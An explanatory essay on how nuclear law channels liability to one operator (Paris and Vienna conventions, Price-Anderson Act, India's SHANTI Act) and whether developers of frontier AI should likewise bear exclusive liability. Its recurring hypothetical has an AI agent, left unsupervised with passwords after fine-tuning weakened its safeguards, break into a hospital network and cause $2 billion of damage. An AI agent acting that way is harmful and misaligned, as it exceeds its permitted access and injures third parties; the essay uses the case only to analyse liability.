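# Who would be the single liable operator for harms from frontier AI

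## How nuclear law picks one liable party

Channeling means directing all liability, or all of its cost, for one kind of accident to one party named in advance. The standard example is nuclear power. When a reactor releases radiation, the people it harms claim compensation from the company that runs the plant, known in law as the operator, even if the firm that built the reactor or supplied a valve was at fault. Several firms also contribute to any frontier AI system (one built on the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and a catastrophe caused by such a system would raise the same question of who pays. Whether legislators could channel liability for AI in the same way depends on what makes a single operator workable for nuclear power.

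Two families of treaties contain the nuclear rule. The older one dates from 1960 and has sixteen member governments, nearly all of them European. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) gives its current text with an official commentary. The *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963) is its worldwide counterpart and came into force in 1977. The IAEA's *Consolidated Text of the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997) contains a later revision, which binds only a minority of the parties. China, South Korea and South Africa have joined none of the conventions but have similar principles in their national law, according to WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from the nuclear transport industry's association. The United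 States is an exception because its law does not channel liability exclusively to the operator, as Faure and Vanden Borre point out in *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (2008).

### Five firms and a hospital

Suppose firm A trains a large AI model. Firm B fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Firm C uses B's version to build an agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on other computers, and sells it to customers. Firm D rents out the computers the agent runs on. Firm E made the chips in D's data centres. The agent then breaks into a hospital network and causes $2 billion of damage.

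Firm A is the model's developer, B is a modifier, and C is the deployer, which uses the system or offers it to customers. D and E are suppliers, which provide inputs but do not run the hazardous activity.

Tort law lets people who suffer harm claim money from whoever wrongly caused it. It does not specify a defendant in advance, so the hospital's lawyers must first decide whom to sue. The usual claim is negligence, and they would have to prove separately for each firm that it took less care than it should have and that this lack of care caused the loss.

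The hospital might argue that A trained a model able to break into networks and tested it too little before releasing it. A would reply that its model refused such tasks until B's fine-tuning weakened the safeguards. B would point to C, which gave the agent passwords and let it run overnight unsupervised. C would answer that it bought a model with a good safety record and could not have foreseen a break-in. The hospital could also sue D and E, and might want to if they are the richest of the five, but it would need to show that renting out computers or making working chips was careless. The defendants hold most of the evidence, including A's test results, B's training data and C's logs.

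Causation may be harder to prove. If the break-in required A's capable model, B's changes and C's lax permissions, each firm can argue that the others' conduct was the decisive cause. The agent may also have broken in even though all five took reasonable care, in which case a negligence claim would fail. Strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, would remove that obstacle. Product liability law sometimes imposes it for defective products, but the hospital would still have to identify the defect and the firm responsible.

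Suppose the hospital wins against A, B and C, and the court puts their shares of responsibility at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Many legal systems make such defendants jointly and severally liable, which means each owes the victim the whole loss. The hospital can then collect the full $2 billion from A, and A has to seek $600 million from B and $400 million from C, a claim known as recourse. If B is a small company with only $50 million, A cannot recover the other $550 million from it, though some courts would make C share that shortfall. In places that hold each defendant only to its own share, the hospital collects $1.45 billion and bears the missing $550 million itself. Liability to outsiders under common law usually has no upper limit, according to the IAEA's *Insurance for Nuclear Installations* (1970), so in practice the limit is the defendants' assets and insurance.

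The governments behind the nuclear treaties worried about this same situation. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary, several parties could be responsible for a nuclear accident, and victims would very likely struggle to establish which of them was legally liable. Negligence would also be hard to prove because the technology was so complex. The governments concluded that general tort law was poorly suited to the risk and wrote a special liability regime.

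### Naming the operator before the accident

Under the special regime, a public authority decides who the operator is, and the court must accept its choice. Article 1 of the Paris Convention defines the operator of a nuclear installation as the person "designated or recognised by the competent public authority" as its operator. The *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* uses nearly the same words and gives the task to the state where the installation is located. The authority usually names the holder of the operating licence, although a state may pick another entity. Nobody can then argue in court that the real operator was the parent company or the contractor in the control room.

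That designation applies to a particular installation. The Paris Convention covers reactors, fuel factories, plants that separate isotopes or reprocess spent fuel, and sites for storing or disposing of nuclear substances. It excludes reactors that power ships or other vehicles. A state may treat several installations that one operator runs on the same site as a single installation, so victims don't have to show which building the radiation came from. The drafters also deliberately excluded uranium mining and radioisotopes that have left the installation ready for use in hospitals and industry, because ordinary law and insurance are adequate for those risks.

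Article 3 makes the operator strictly liable for nuclear damage from an accident in its installation, or from an accident involving nuclear substances that came from there. The victim still has to prove that the accident caused the damage, but if a nuclear accident and an ordinary one, such as a fire, together cause harm that nobody can reasonably separate, all of it counts as nuclear damage.

Under Article 6, victims may claim only against the operator or, where national law allows it, directly against the operator's insurer. No one else is liable, including the suppliers. An operator that has paid can recover money only from an individual who meant to cause nuclear damage, or from a firm that expressly agreed to this in a contract. If radiation from a reactor had done the hospital's $2 billion of damage, its lawyers would have had one defendant and no need to prove fault, and there would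 have been no long second round of lawsuits like the one among A, B and C.

To ensure that operators can pay, Article 10 requires them to hold insurance or another financial guarantee, normally of at least €700 million, with lower amounts for low-risk installations and for transport. An insurer that wants to cancel must give the authorities at least two months' notice. If the insurance falls short, the state must make up the difference, up to the required minimum. National law usually caps the operator's liability, though WNTI lists Germany, Japan and Switzerland as exceptions with unlimited liability.

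### When the material moves

Nuclear fuel travels from the factory to the reactor and, once spent, to a store or a reprocessing plant. In transit it is on nobody's licensed site, so the treaties ensure that an operator is liable for it at every point of the journey.

Spain and France both belong to the Paris Convention. If a Spanish reactor operator sends spent fuel by lorry to a French reprocessing plant, the Spanish operator is liable for any nuclear accident on the road until liability passes to the French operator. That happens at the time expressly set in a written contract between them or, if there is no such term, when the French operator takes charge of the fuel. Article 4 states this rule separately for the sender and the receiver, so that the receiver's liability begins when the sender's ends. Article II of the *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* has the same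 two triggers in the same order.

Several further rules keep the hand-over honest:

- Under the Paris text, liability can pass to the receiving operator only if that operator has a direct economic interest in the material. Presumably this stops firms from parking the liability with a friendly operator in a country with lower limits.

- The liable operator must give the carrier a certificate from its insurer. This states the operator's name, the amount and duration of the cover, and the material and journey to which it applies, and the insurer may not dispute it afterwards. A public authority confirms on the same certificate that the named firm is an operator in the treaty's sense. States may waive the certificate for journeys within their own borders.

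- A haulage company can take the operator's place, but only if it asks to, the operator consents, the public authority approves and the haulier has the required financial cover. For that journey the law then treats the haulier as the operator of an installation.

- If the shipment goes to a country outside the treaty, the sender stays liable until someone unloads the material there. For a shipment from such a country, the receiving operator becomes liable once the material is on board, provided it agreed in writing to the shipment.

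Under Article 5 of the Paris Convention, if fuel has passed through several installations and causes damage while it is in the latest one, none of the previous operators is liable. For example, a fuel factory that made a bad batch years ago would not be liable to the victims.

More than one operator can still be liable for an accident, though each will be an operator that some state has already named. If a ship carries material from two plants and a single accident involves both loads, the plants' operators are jointly and severally liable. Under the Vienna rule, this applies only to the extent that the damage from each load is not reasonably separable.

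Theft is a harder case because nobody hands the material over. Neither the current Paris articles on who is liable nor those in the IAEA's 1997 Vienna text contain a separate clause for stolen, lost or abandoned material, so the general rules have to settle who is liable.

Suppose thieves take a cask of the spent fuel after it has reached the French plant, and it later contaminates a town. Article 5(c) of the Paris Convention applies because the fuel has been in more than one installation and is now in none. The liable party must be either the operator of the last installation that held the fuel or an operator that has since taken charge of it or accepted liability for it by written contract. The thieves have taken charge of the cask, but no public authority has designated them as an operator, so the French operator is liable. If the fuel had only ever been in one installation, that installation's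 operator would be liable under Article 3, which covers substances that came from the installation. The Vienna text gives the same result, because an operator stays liable for material from its plant until another operator assumes liability or takes charge of the material.

The same reasoning applies to a cask that someone loses at sea or leaves in a field. This is an interpretation of the general articles, not an explicit rule in any treaty, but the wording is hard to interpret any other way.

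This is hard on the operator. Victims cannot claim against the thief under the convention, because Article 6 allows claims only against the operator. The operator can recover its payments from the thief only if he intended to cause nuclear damage, so it could not recover them from a man who stole the cask to sell the metal. The convention exempts the operator from liability for accidents directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, but the exemption does not cover ordinary crime, and Faure and Vanden Borre note that the international regime does not exclude liability for terrorism either. The operator therefore has a strong reason to guard its material.

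### What a single operator depends on

The channeling rules depend on five facts about the nuclear industry, though neither treaty lists conditions for channeling. Each fact, if it were false, would weaken the scheme in a different way.

1. The operator is identifiable in advance. States get this almost for free, since they license reactors for safety reasons anyway and the licence already has a name on it. The weak point is an activity that the authorities do not know about. A secret plant would have no designated operator, and its victims would be back to searching for a defendant.

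2. The operator controls the hazard. Oddly, the legal definition does not require this; a state could in principle designate a firm that never enters the plant. But the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary justifies the operator's liability by saying that operators are in the best position to ensure the safety of their installations. Economists would call such a party the least-cost avoider, the one able to prevent the harm most cheaply. If the law names someone else, victims may still get their money, but the threat of liability then presses on a firm that can do little to prevent the accident.

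3. The operator can pay, or can buy insurance. A firm that cannot pay the damages it owes is judgment-proof, and liability beyond its assets does not deter it. Even the nuclear industry has struggled here. Governments agreed on the €700 million minimum in 2004, and in July 2008 it was still not in force, partly because operators had apparently failed to find insurers for that amount, as Faure and Vanden Borre report. It took effect in 2022. The hospital's $2 billion loss is more than twice that sum.

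4. The operator is within reach of the courts. A reactor cannot leave the country, and its owner needs a local licence to keep running it. The treaties add that, as a rule, only the courts of the state where the accident happened may hear the claims, that this state must settle on a single court, and that the other member states must enforce the judgment. Between countries with no such treaty in common, WNTI warns, people harmed across a border would first have to establish which court is competent, which country's law applies and who has to compensate them.

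5. There is a clear moment of hand-over. A contract can fix it, or the receiving operator's taking charge of the material can. Both work because nuclear material is a physical thing. When the cask arrives in France it is no longer in Spain, the Spanish operator can do nothing more with it, and there is never a second copy for which somebody else might be responsible.

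## Two ways to shield suppliers

The nuclear treaties protect suppliers through legal channeling, while American law uses economic channeling. Faure and Vanden Borre explain that legal channeling bars claims against anyone but the operator, whereas economic channeling leaves ordinary tort law in force and shifts only the cost. Under American law, victims can therefore sue suppliers, but the operator's side pays.

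If legislators used legal channeling to make the developer, firm A, liable for AI harms, the hospital could sue only A for its $2 billion, even if the worst mistake was C's decision to give the agent passwords and leave it unsupervised. No court would examine what C did. Under economic channeling, the hospital could sue any of the five firms. A court could find C careless and order it to pay, but A's insurance would cover the bill, so C would keep its money under either method.

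### American suppliers and the Harvard report

Abraham recounts in *Nuclear Liability* that the American government ran every nuclear facility in the country until 1954, so it was liable for any accident. Congress then allowed private companies to own and operate reactors. Under ordinary tort law, an accident could now ruin the company running the reactor and the companies that designed it, built it or made its parts. Few of them wanted to take that risk. A 1957 Senate report called liability "a major roadblock" to private investment.

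Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. An operator had to buy $60 million of private insurance, the most the market then offered, and the government promised another $500 million. Both layers covered suppliers as well as the operator. The Act capped the combined liability of everyone liable for an accident at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with payments from reactor owners, and by 1982 it had effectively ended the federal guarantee for large reactors.

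According to Abraham, another motive for the 1957 Act was that American suppliers wanted to sell in Western Europe but would not expose themselves to claims for accidents there. The Act did little to protect them abroad, though, and in 1959 Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, published a study, *International Problems of Financial Protection against Nuclear Risk*. It concluded that the easiest way to protect suppliers was to abolish tort claims against them and send every claim to the operator. Governments wrote that rule into the Paris Convention a year later, and Faure and Vanden Borre consider the protection of American suppliers the main reason. The United States never adopted the rule at home.

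The Harvard report gave several reasons, which Abraham summarises, and some are stronger than others. One was that the operator controls a part once the supplier has delivered it, so the operator should also take over the liability. This is convincing when someone at the plant later mistreats the part, but much less so when the part has a hidden flaw, because the supplier created the flaw before delivering it.

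The report's other aims were to keep costs and litigation down, encourage investment, and make it easier for victims to recover money, especially when an accident crossed a border. It also warned that plaintiffs might sue suppliers because suppliers had more money than operators. Suppliers therefore have good reason to want a shield, but it is less clear why victims should accept one. If the supplier is the richest party, barring claims against it removes the defendant best able to pay, and victims are better off only if the operator carries enough insurance to make up the difference. According to Abraham, no other industry had excluded its suppliers from liability in this way.

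### One policy for everyone

The American shield depends on two definitions in the 1957 Act. A "person indemnified" is whoever signs an indemnity agreement with the government, or "any other person who may be liable for public liability". Public liability means "any legal liability arising out of or resulting from a nuclear incident". Together these definitions create what lawyers call omnibus coverage. If a court holds a valve maker liable for a release of radiation, it is a person indemnified even though it has signed nothing and paid no premium.

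For a commercial reactor, the first layer of that cover is a single insurance policy that the operator buys from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. In such a pool, each company states every year how much it is willing to risk on nuclear accidents, the pool offers the total as cover, and after an accident each member pays its agreed share. The policy covers the operator and anyone else a court holds liable.

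This arrangement also appeals to insurers because it limits how much they can lose on one accident. Suppose the operator, the reactor's designer and a valve maker each bought a separate policy for $500 million. Few companies insure nuclear risks, so largely the same insurers would be behind all three policies, and one accident could cost them $1.5 billion. This is known as stacking, and an insurer that feared it would offer much less on each policy. When everyone shares one policy, the pool can lose only $500 million on an accident, however many firms the victims sue. Faure and Vanden Borre report that insurers offer much more cover for nuclear risks than for conventional industrial ones, partly because each member of a pool knows exactly how much it could lose. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary on the Paris Convention makes a similar argument for legal channeling, which is that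 if suppliers do not need their own nuclear insurance, all the available cover can go to the operator.

American insurers have also blocked the other way losses could accumulate. All property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. A valve maker's ordinary business insurance would therefore pay nothing after a reactor accident, leaving the operator's policy as its only cover.

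The lawsuits over the 1979 Three Mile Island accident show how this works in court. Residents near the Pennsylvania plant sued the operator and the companies that had designed and built the reactor. Faure and Vanden Borre report that a single law firm represented all the defendants. In most lawsuits that would be a serious conflict of interest, because each defendant would want to blame the others. Here they had little to gain from that, since the same insurance would cover whoever lost. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

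The amounts have grown a great deal since then. The NRC gives these current figures:

- The first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025.

- If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. That makes about $15 billion.

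- If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers, each owner can owe up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

The two layers together come to about $16.3 billion. Payments in the second layer are called retrospective premiums because reactor owners pay them only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the charge is the same for every reactor of 100 megawatts or more, so the owner of a well-run plant pays as much per reactor as the owner of a badly run one.

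### A faulty valve and a $10 billion accident

Suppose a valve with a hidden crack fails in a reactor and causes $10 billion of damage to people living nearby. The valve maker has $1 billion in assets and the operator has $6 billion. The crack was the valve maker's fault, although the operator might have found it with a more thorough inspection.

Under ordinary tort law, the victims can sue the operator, the valve maker and anyone else who may have contributed. They would probably claim that the valve was defective and that the operator inspected it carelessly, and each company would blame the other. If the victims win against both and the companies are jointly and severally liable, the victims can collect from either company until its money runs out. Both companies go bankrupt, and the victims receive at most $7 billion, less their legal costs.

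Under legal channeling, the victims can sue only the operator, and they do not have to prove it was careless. The valve maker pays nothing unless it agreed in its contract to reimburse the operator. How much the victims receive depends on where the accident happens. In the European countries that belong to a supplementary treaty, the operator's insurance pays the first €700 million, the state where the reactor stands pays the next €500 million, and the member states together pay another €300 million. If national law limits the operator's liability to the minimum, this total of €1.5 billion would cover less than a fifth of the loss. In a country with unlimited liability, such as Germany, the victims could also claim the operator's other assets.

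Under economic channeling in the United States, the victims can again sue both companies. They may not have to prove fault, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which stops the defendants from using the usual tort defences and makes liability strict in practice. The operator's insurers pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor, which is well below the limit of $158 million. They pay in yearly instalments, but Faure and Vanden Borre say the Commission can advance the money so victims do not have to wait. The valve maker pays nothing, even if the court finds it entirely at fault.

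| | Ordinary tort | Legal channeling | Economic channeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom victims can sue | Operator, valve maker, others who contributed | Operator only | Operator, valve maker, others who contributed |
| Who pays | Both companies, until their assets run out | Operator and its insurer, then governments | Operator's insurers, then the owners of all 95 reactors |
| Valve maker's payment | Up to $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
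| Victims receive | Up to $7 billion | €1.5 billion at the treaty minimum, more in some countries | $10 billion |

The American victims do best here because the operators of 95 reactors share the cost, not because the victims could sue the valve maker. A European country could make its operators pool their money in the same way and still keep its ban on suing suppliers. Faure and Vanden Borre discuss proposals for this.

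Because of the pooling, American law also doesn't put the whole cost on one party in practice. If the operator owns only the damaged reactor, its share of the second layer is $100 million, or 1 per cent of the loss. Its competitors pay most of the rest, even though they neither made nor installed the cracked valve.

A still larger accident would exceed the limit. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Hanson (2021), the Commission's chairman, approved a draft report to Congress that puts the damage from the Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion, over twelve times what the American scheme can raise. The victims of such an accident in the United States could not recover the difference from the valve maker, because the limit covers everyone who is liable. They would depend on Congress to vote them more money.

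### How far the indemnity reaches

The phrase "any other person" has no obvious limit, and a recent case tested how far it goes. The case involved the part of the Price-Anderson Act that covers government contractors. That part uses the same definition of a person indemnified, but the government itself promises to pay instead of a pool of insurers.

Mallinckrodt, a company in St. Louis, processed uranium for the American atomic weapons programme from 1942. In 1962 it signed an agreement under which the government would indemnify it "and other persons indemnified". In 1966 the government sold about 117,000 tons of leftover radioactive material, and Cotter Corporation acquired some of it in the late 1960s. Cotter held a government licence for the material but had no contract to work for the government. In 2012 people in the St. Louis area sued Mallinckrodt, Cotter and others, alleging that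 radioactive material had made them seriously ill. Cotter settled, then asked the government to reimburse it.

A lower court dismissed Cotter's claim because it found that the indemnity covered only the period when Mallinckrodt was working under its contract. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in February 2025 in *Cotter Corp., N.S.L. v. United States* (2025), relying on the Price-Anderson Act's definitions. Cotter could be a "person indemnified" because it faced legal liability for harm from radioactive material. For accidents inside the United States, the Act does not require such a person to have worked under a government contract. *Federal Circuit Broadly Interprets Indemnity Provisions in the Price-Anderson Act*, a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, concludes that the indemnity depends on the hazard of the material, regardless of who later owns it.

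The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that Cotter was merely a private buyer further down the line, according to the Fed Circuit Blog's *United States v. Cotter Corp*. The justices declined to hear the case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Passes on US Challenge to Nuclear Indemnification Ruling* (2026). The ruling stands, but Cotter has not yet won the $15 million it seeks. The Federal Circuit decided only that Cotter's claim was plausible enough to continue, and the lower court still has to hear it.

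Eight days earlier, the Supreme Court had declined to hear a different appeal by Cotter and an electricity company. Nuclear News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (2026) reports that this left in place a decision allowing other St. Louis residents to bring tort claims under state law. This is an example of economic channeling, since people who say the material harmed them can sue Cotter, and Cotter can ask the government to pay.

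The case also shows a drawback of economic channeling. The party that pays promises to cover people it may never have heard of, for things they do with the material decades later, whereas under legal channeling it knows it will cover only one defendant. The Price-Anderson Act makes that promise bearable by limiting the total owed for each accident. Without such a limit, it is hard to see who would make it.

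### Fitting the American method into a treaty

By the 1990s most nuclear treaties assumed legal channeling, so the United States could not join them without rewriting its law. Governments got around this with the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which any country can join and which adds an international fund to each member's own money. The NEI (2021), the American nuclear industry's trade association, says the convention requires every member to channel liability. The convention's annex sets out the usual rule that only the operator is liable.

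As an exception, Article 2 of the annex treats a country's law as meeting the rule if the law had three features on 1 January 1995 and has kept them since. It must impose strict liability when an accident causes substantial damage outside the plant, indemnify anyone other than the operator who is legally liable, and make at least 1 billion Special Drawing Rights available for an accident at a civil power plant. (A Special Drawing Right is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and was worth about $1.64 in July 2008.) The drafters were describing the Price-Anderson Act. No other country can now adopt such a law and claim the exception, because the date has passed.

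The United States ratified the convention in 2008, and it came into force in 2015. According to the NRC, it currently adds only about $57 million for an accident on American soil, which is small compared with $16 billion. American suppliers gain more from it abroad. In the 2007 statute implementing the convention, Congress found that suppliers faced "potentially unlimited liability" for accidents in other countries, and that the convention would make their liability predictable.

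Congress also made suppliers pay for the benefit. When an accident abroad triggers an American contribution to the international fund, the Treasury pays first and nuclear suppliers must reimburse it. Faure and Vanden Borre put the contribution at roughly $65 million to $164 million, depending on how many countries join. This is one of the few places in nuclear law where suppliers as a group pay towards an accident. The statute requires a formula that bases each supplier's share on risk, including the hazards that would follow if its goods or services failed.

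### Whether shielded suppliers take less care

Faure and Vanden Borre's main objection to legal channeling is that a supplier nobody can sue has lost a reason to be careful. Suppose the valve maker could have found the crack with a $1 million X-ray inspection, and that skipping it adds a 1 in 500 chance of the $10 billion accident. The expected damage from skipping it is $20 million, far more than the inspection costs. If the maker is liable, it stands to lose its whole $1 billion in an accident, an expected loss of $2 million, so it will pay for the inspection even though it could never pay for all the damage. If the law shields it, liability gives it no reason to inspect.

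They accept that legal channeling saves money on lawsuits, but doubt that the saving outweighs this loss. Their criticism belongs to a longer economic debate that includes Michael Trebilcock and Ralph Winter's *The Economics of Nuclear Accident Law* (1997), which they cite. The lawyer Evelyne Ameye also asked, in the title of a 2010 article, whether channeling was sustainable or whether nuclear architects and engineers should be liable.

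The Harvard report had an answer, for which Abraham cites Ameye's article. An operator that must pay for every accident will buy only from suppliers with the best reputation for safety. Its contracts can also require inspections or make the supplier promise to reimburse it, which the Paris Convention allows. In the example, an operator that expected to pay the full $10 billion would gladly spend $1 million more on an X-rayed valve. The supplier would then take care because its customer demanded it, so the shield would do no harm.

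This is a good answer when the operator bears the full loss, but in practice it bears much less. A one-reactor American operator would owe $100 million in the second layer, so a 1 in 500 chance of the accident costs it only $200,000 in expected payments, which is not enough to justify the inspection. Its insurance premium gives it a little more incentive to reduce risk. When Faure and Vanden Borre wrote, American Nuclear Insurers rated each reactor on twelve risk indicators and could lower its premium by up to 20 per cent or raise it by up to 30 per cent. On today's average premium of $1.1 million, a 20 per cent discount would be worth $220,000 a year.

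The operator has a stronger reason to buy good valves because an accident would destroy its reactor. According to the draft report that Hanson approved, cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid out in claims and legal costs. A 1 in 500 chance of a bill that size has an expected cost of almost $2 million, which would justify the inspection. But operators must now carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site for cleanup costs too, so a careful purchaser is again protecting its insurer's money as much as its own.

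The Harvard answer has two further problems. An operator can reject a supplier with a bad reputation, but it may be unable to see a crack inside a new valve or to judge whether the maker's inspectors did their work properly. And it can insist on a promise of reimbursement only if it can turn to another supplier. Suppliers got the shield because they refused to accept liability, so they would presumably also refuse a contract that gave it back to them. Safety regulation has to make up for much of this, and Faure and Vanden Borre treat liability as a complement to it. Shielding suppliers would therefore be riskier in an industry with weaker regulators.

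Faure and Vanden Borre prefer the American method because it leaves suppliers open to lawsuits while avoiding most of the legal expense. Their argument about incentives is weaker than it looks. They write that American suppliers remain fully exposed to liability, but they also explain that the operator's cover pays what suppliers owe. A lawsuit that costs a valve maker nothing gives it little reason to inspect its valves. They suggest that the operator's insurer could recover the money from a careless supplier, but the same policy covers that supplier, so the insurer would be suing its own customer. The supplier would still face the embarrassment of losing in public, but even that shrinks if all the defendants hire one law firm and nobody has an interest in establishing who was at fault.

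### India's recourse clause and its repeal

India tried a compromise in its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010. The operator had to pay victims, up to a limit of 15 billion rupees for a large reactor, but had broader rights to recover the money afterwards than under the treaties. According to PRS Legislative Research, which analyses bills for Indian legislators, the operator could recover money if a contract allowed it, if someone had caused the accident on purpose, or if the supplier had provided defective equipment or materials. The treaties leave out the last ground. Section 17(b) of the Act covered "patent or latent defects" in what the supplier provided, as well as poor services, so it would have applied to the cracked valve.

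Abraham connects this clause with the Harvard report's remark about deep pockets. India's reactor operators were state-controlled companies when he wrote, and foreign suppliers were likely to have far more money. The clause also had broad political support. According to South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers*, the Bharatiya Janata Party, then in opposition, joined left-wing parties in 2010 to stop the government from weakening it.

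The law exposed foreign suppliers to open-ended liability and was a key factor in their reluctance to enter the Indian market, according to *SHANTI Act*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. "Open-ended" seems too strong for the recourse clause alone, since an operator could recover only what it had paid, and the Act capped that payment at 15 billion rupees. But the Act also preserved the possibility of ordinary tort claims outside its scheme, and those had no such cap. In 2015 the Obama administration backed an insurance pool to take over the suppliers' risk. CSIS's *Back in Play* reports that the pool attracted little interest because companies worried about the cost of the insurance and the remaining liability.

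In December 2025 a government led by the same Bharatiya Janata Party removed the clause through the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. Under Section 16 an operator can no longer recover money from a supplier merely because the equipment was defective. It can still do so if their contract allows it or if someone caused the accident deliberately, which puts India close to the Paris rule. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), an Indian law firm, says the change brings India into line with the Convention on Supplementary Compensation.

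The SHANTI Act also changed the operator's liability limit, which now depends on the size of the plant and ranges from 1 billion to 30 billion rupees. The government pays any compensation needed above that limit, up to 300 million Special Drawing Rights. Victims also have fewer places to take a claim. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* points out that Section 81 keeps civil courts from hearing matters that the Act assigns to the government and its special claims bodies, whereas the 2010 Act had left room for tort suits against operators.

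Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, objects that the old clause gave suppliers a critical incentive for safety, because a defective part could cost them money. India's experience cannot show whether she is right. The clause could make foreign reactor companies more careful only if they sold reactors in India, and it was one of the things that discouraged them from doing so.

The repeal leaves Indian operators with the protection that the Harvard report recommended: choosing suppliers well and negotiating good contracts. They may now ask a foreign supplier to accept responsibility for defects by contract. A company that stayed away because a statute imposed that responsibility seems unlikely to agree, unless the operator accepts a low limit on it or pays much more for the reactor.

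## The case for making the developer liable

Nuclear law shields the company that built a reactor and makes the company that runs it pay. Some AI proposals would nearly reverse this by making the developer, which trained the model, pay for a catastrophe even if another company was using the model at the time. Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, argues for a version with most of the features of nuclear law in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of frontier models would bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences.

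### Trout's proposal

A Critical AI Occurrence is an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. Trout leaves the exact test to legislators, who might use a money threshold, a list of technical failures, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the kind of target. The hospital break-in would probably count if the test were damage to critical infrastructure, but not if it were a $10 billion threshold. The hospital could sue only firm A if the break-in counted, but could sue all five firms under ordinary tort law if it didn't. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which considers nuclear-style liability for AI, predicts disputes over which events count as an insurable "AI incident". Such incidents may be harder to identify than a release of radiation, which instruments can measure.

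A would be strictly liable, but could still argue that the hospital wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage afterwards. Because A's liability would be exclusive, B, C, D and E would owe the hospital nothing.

Trout would cap liability well above what developers could pay from their own assets, with compulsory insurance to back it. He doubts that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. The hospital's $2 billion claim is far below that level, so the cap would not affect it.

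Trout gives several reasons for making the insurance compulsory. Developers are partly judgment-proof, and the most successful ones are probably those that most underestimate the risks, since they will have spent less time and money on caution. A premium makes such a company pay in advance for risks it underestimates. He also expects insurers to inspect developers, model the risks and press for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers do. A follow-up, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), describes the proposal as covering only "a narrow set of non-product catastrophic accidents", which presumably leaves claims over ordinary defective products to existing law.

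### Why the developer, and why nobody else

Trout gives one set of reasons for making the developer liable and another for excluding everyone else. The two are separate because someone could accept that the developer should pay the most without accepting that everyone else should pay nothing.

Trout chooses the developer, A, mainly because he considers it the least-cost avoider. A selects the training data, tests the model and decides when to release it. C becomes less able to prevent harm as the agent does more by itself, because C has fewer chances to step in, and as A comes to know more about the model than C does. Trout also cites the legal scholar David Vladeck, who argues that developers can better absorb the cost of accidents or spread it among their customers. Trout concludes from the research on least-cost avoiders that developers should bear "greater liability", which is a weaker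 claim than exclusive liability.

He argues that exclusive liability leaves less to litigate, because there is only one possible defendant. It also lets insurers commit more money because, as with nuclear insurance, they need not worry that one accident will trigger several policies.

The insurance argument supports a single policy, but one policy can protect several defendants, as in the American nuclear scheme. Trout presents exclusive liability as part of the nuclear precedent, and most of his nuclear examples are American, yet the United States never made its nuclear operators exclusively liable. If A's policy covered everyone in the chain, insurers could commit just as much money and a court could still examine what C did. Saving legal costs would then be the only reason left to bar claims against C.

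Insurers also have to be willing to sell the cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reported in December 2025 that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen by then. By September 2026 the market looked worse. Gregory Allen of the research institute CSIS wrote about insurers withdrawing from AI in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), which proposes four policy measures to build up the market. Requiring developers to buy insurance cannot force insurers to offer it. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity, and he would have the government back risks that they cannot cover at all.

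### What the economists found

Trout's claim about least-cost avoiders relies partly on *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* by Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022). They agree that autonomous AI shifts control from users to producers, and that liability should shift with it. They also prefer strict liability for rare accidents that harm many people at once, because courts would struggle to apply a fault rule to them.

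They give an example. Suppose proper care would have left a 1 per cent chance of an accident, and the firm's carelessness raised it to 5 per cent. The carelessness then accounts for four fifths of the risk, so the firm should pay €800,000 after a €1 million accident. A court must know both percentages to reach that figure. Nobody could give it reliable percentages the first time an AI agent wrecks a hospital network, whereas under strict liability it would need to know only the size of the loss.

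However, Buiten and colleagues do not support Trout on exclusivity. They call the owners and users of an AI system its operators, so C is an operator in their sense. C decides when to use the system and can watch it at work, and they think it appropriate for such a firm to bear some of the liability.

Their analysis of accidents with two responsible parties depends on how the parties' precautions combine. In some cases, either precaution is enough. If A's model reliably refused to break into networks, it would not matter much which passwords C gave it. The law can then name one party in advance, and if the two bargain efficiently, the one who can take precautions more cheaply will do so. In other cases, each precaution is useless without the other, as when a self-driving car needs both working sensors and working software. If courts cannot verify what each party did in these cases, the economists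 find that making only one party liable leads to too little care, even if the parties can sign contracts. They think high-risk activities are especially likely to be of this kind.

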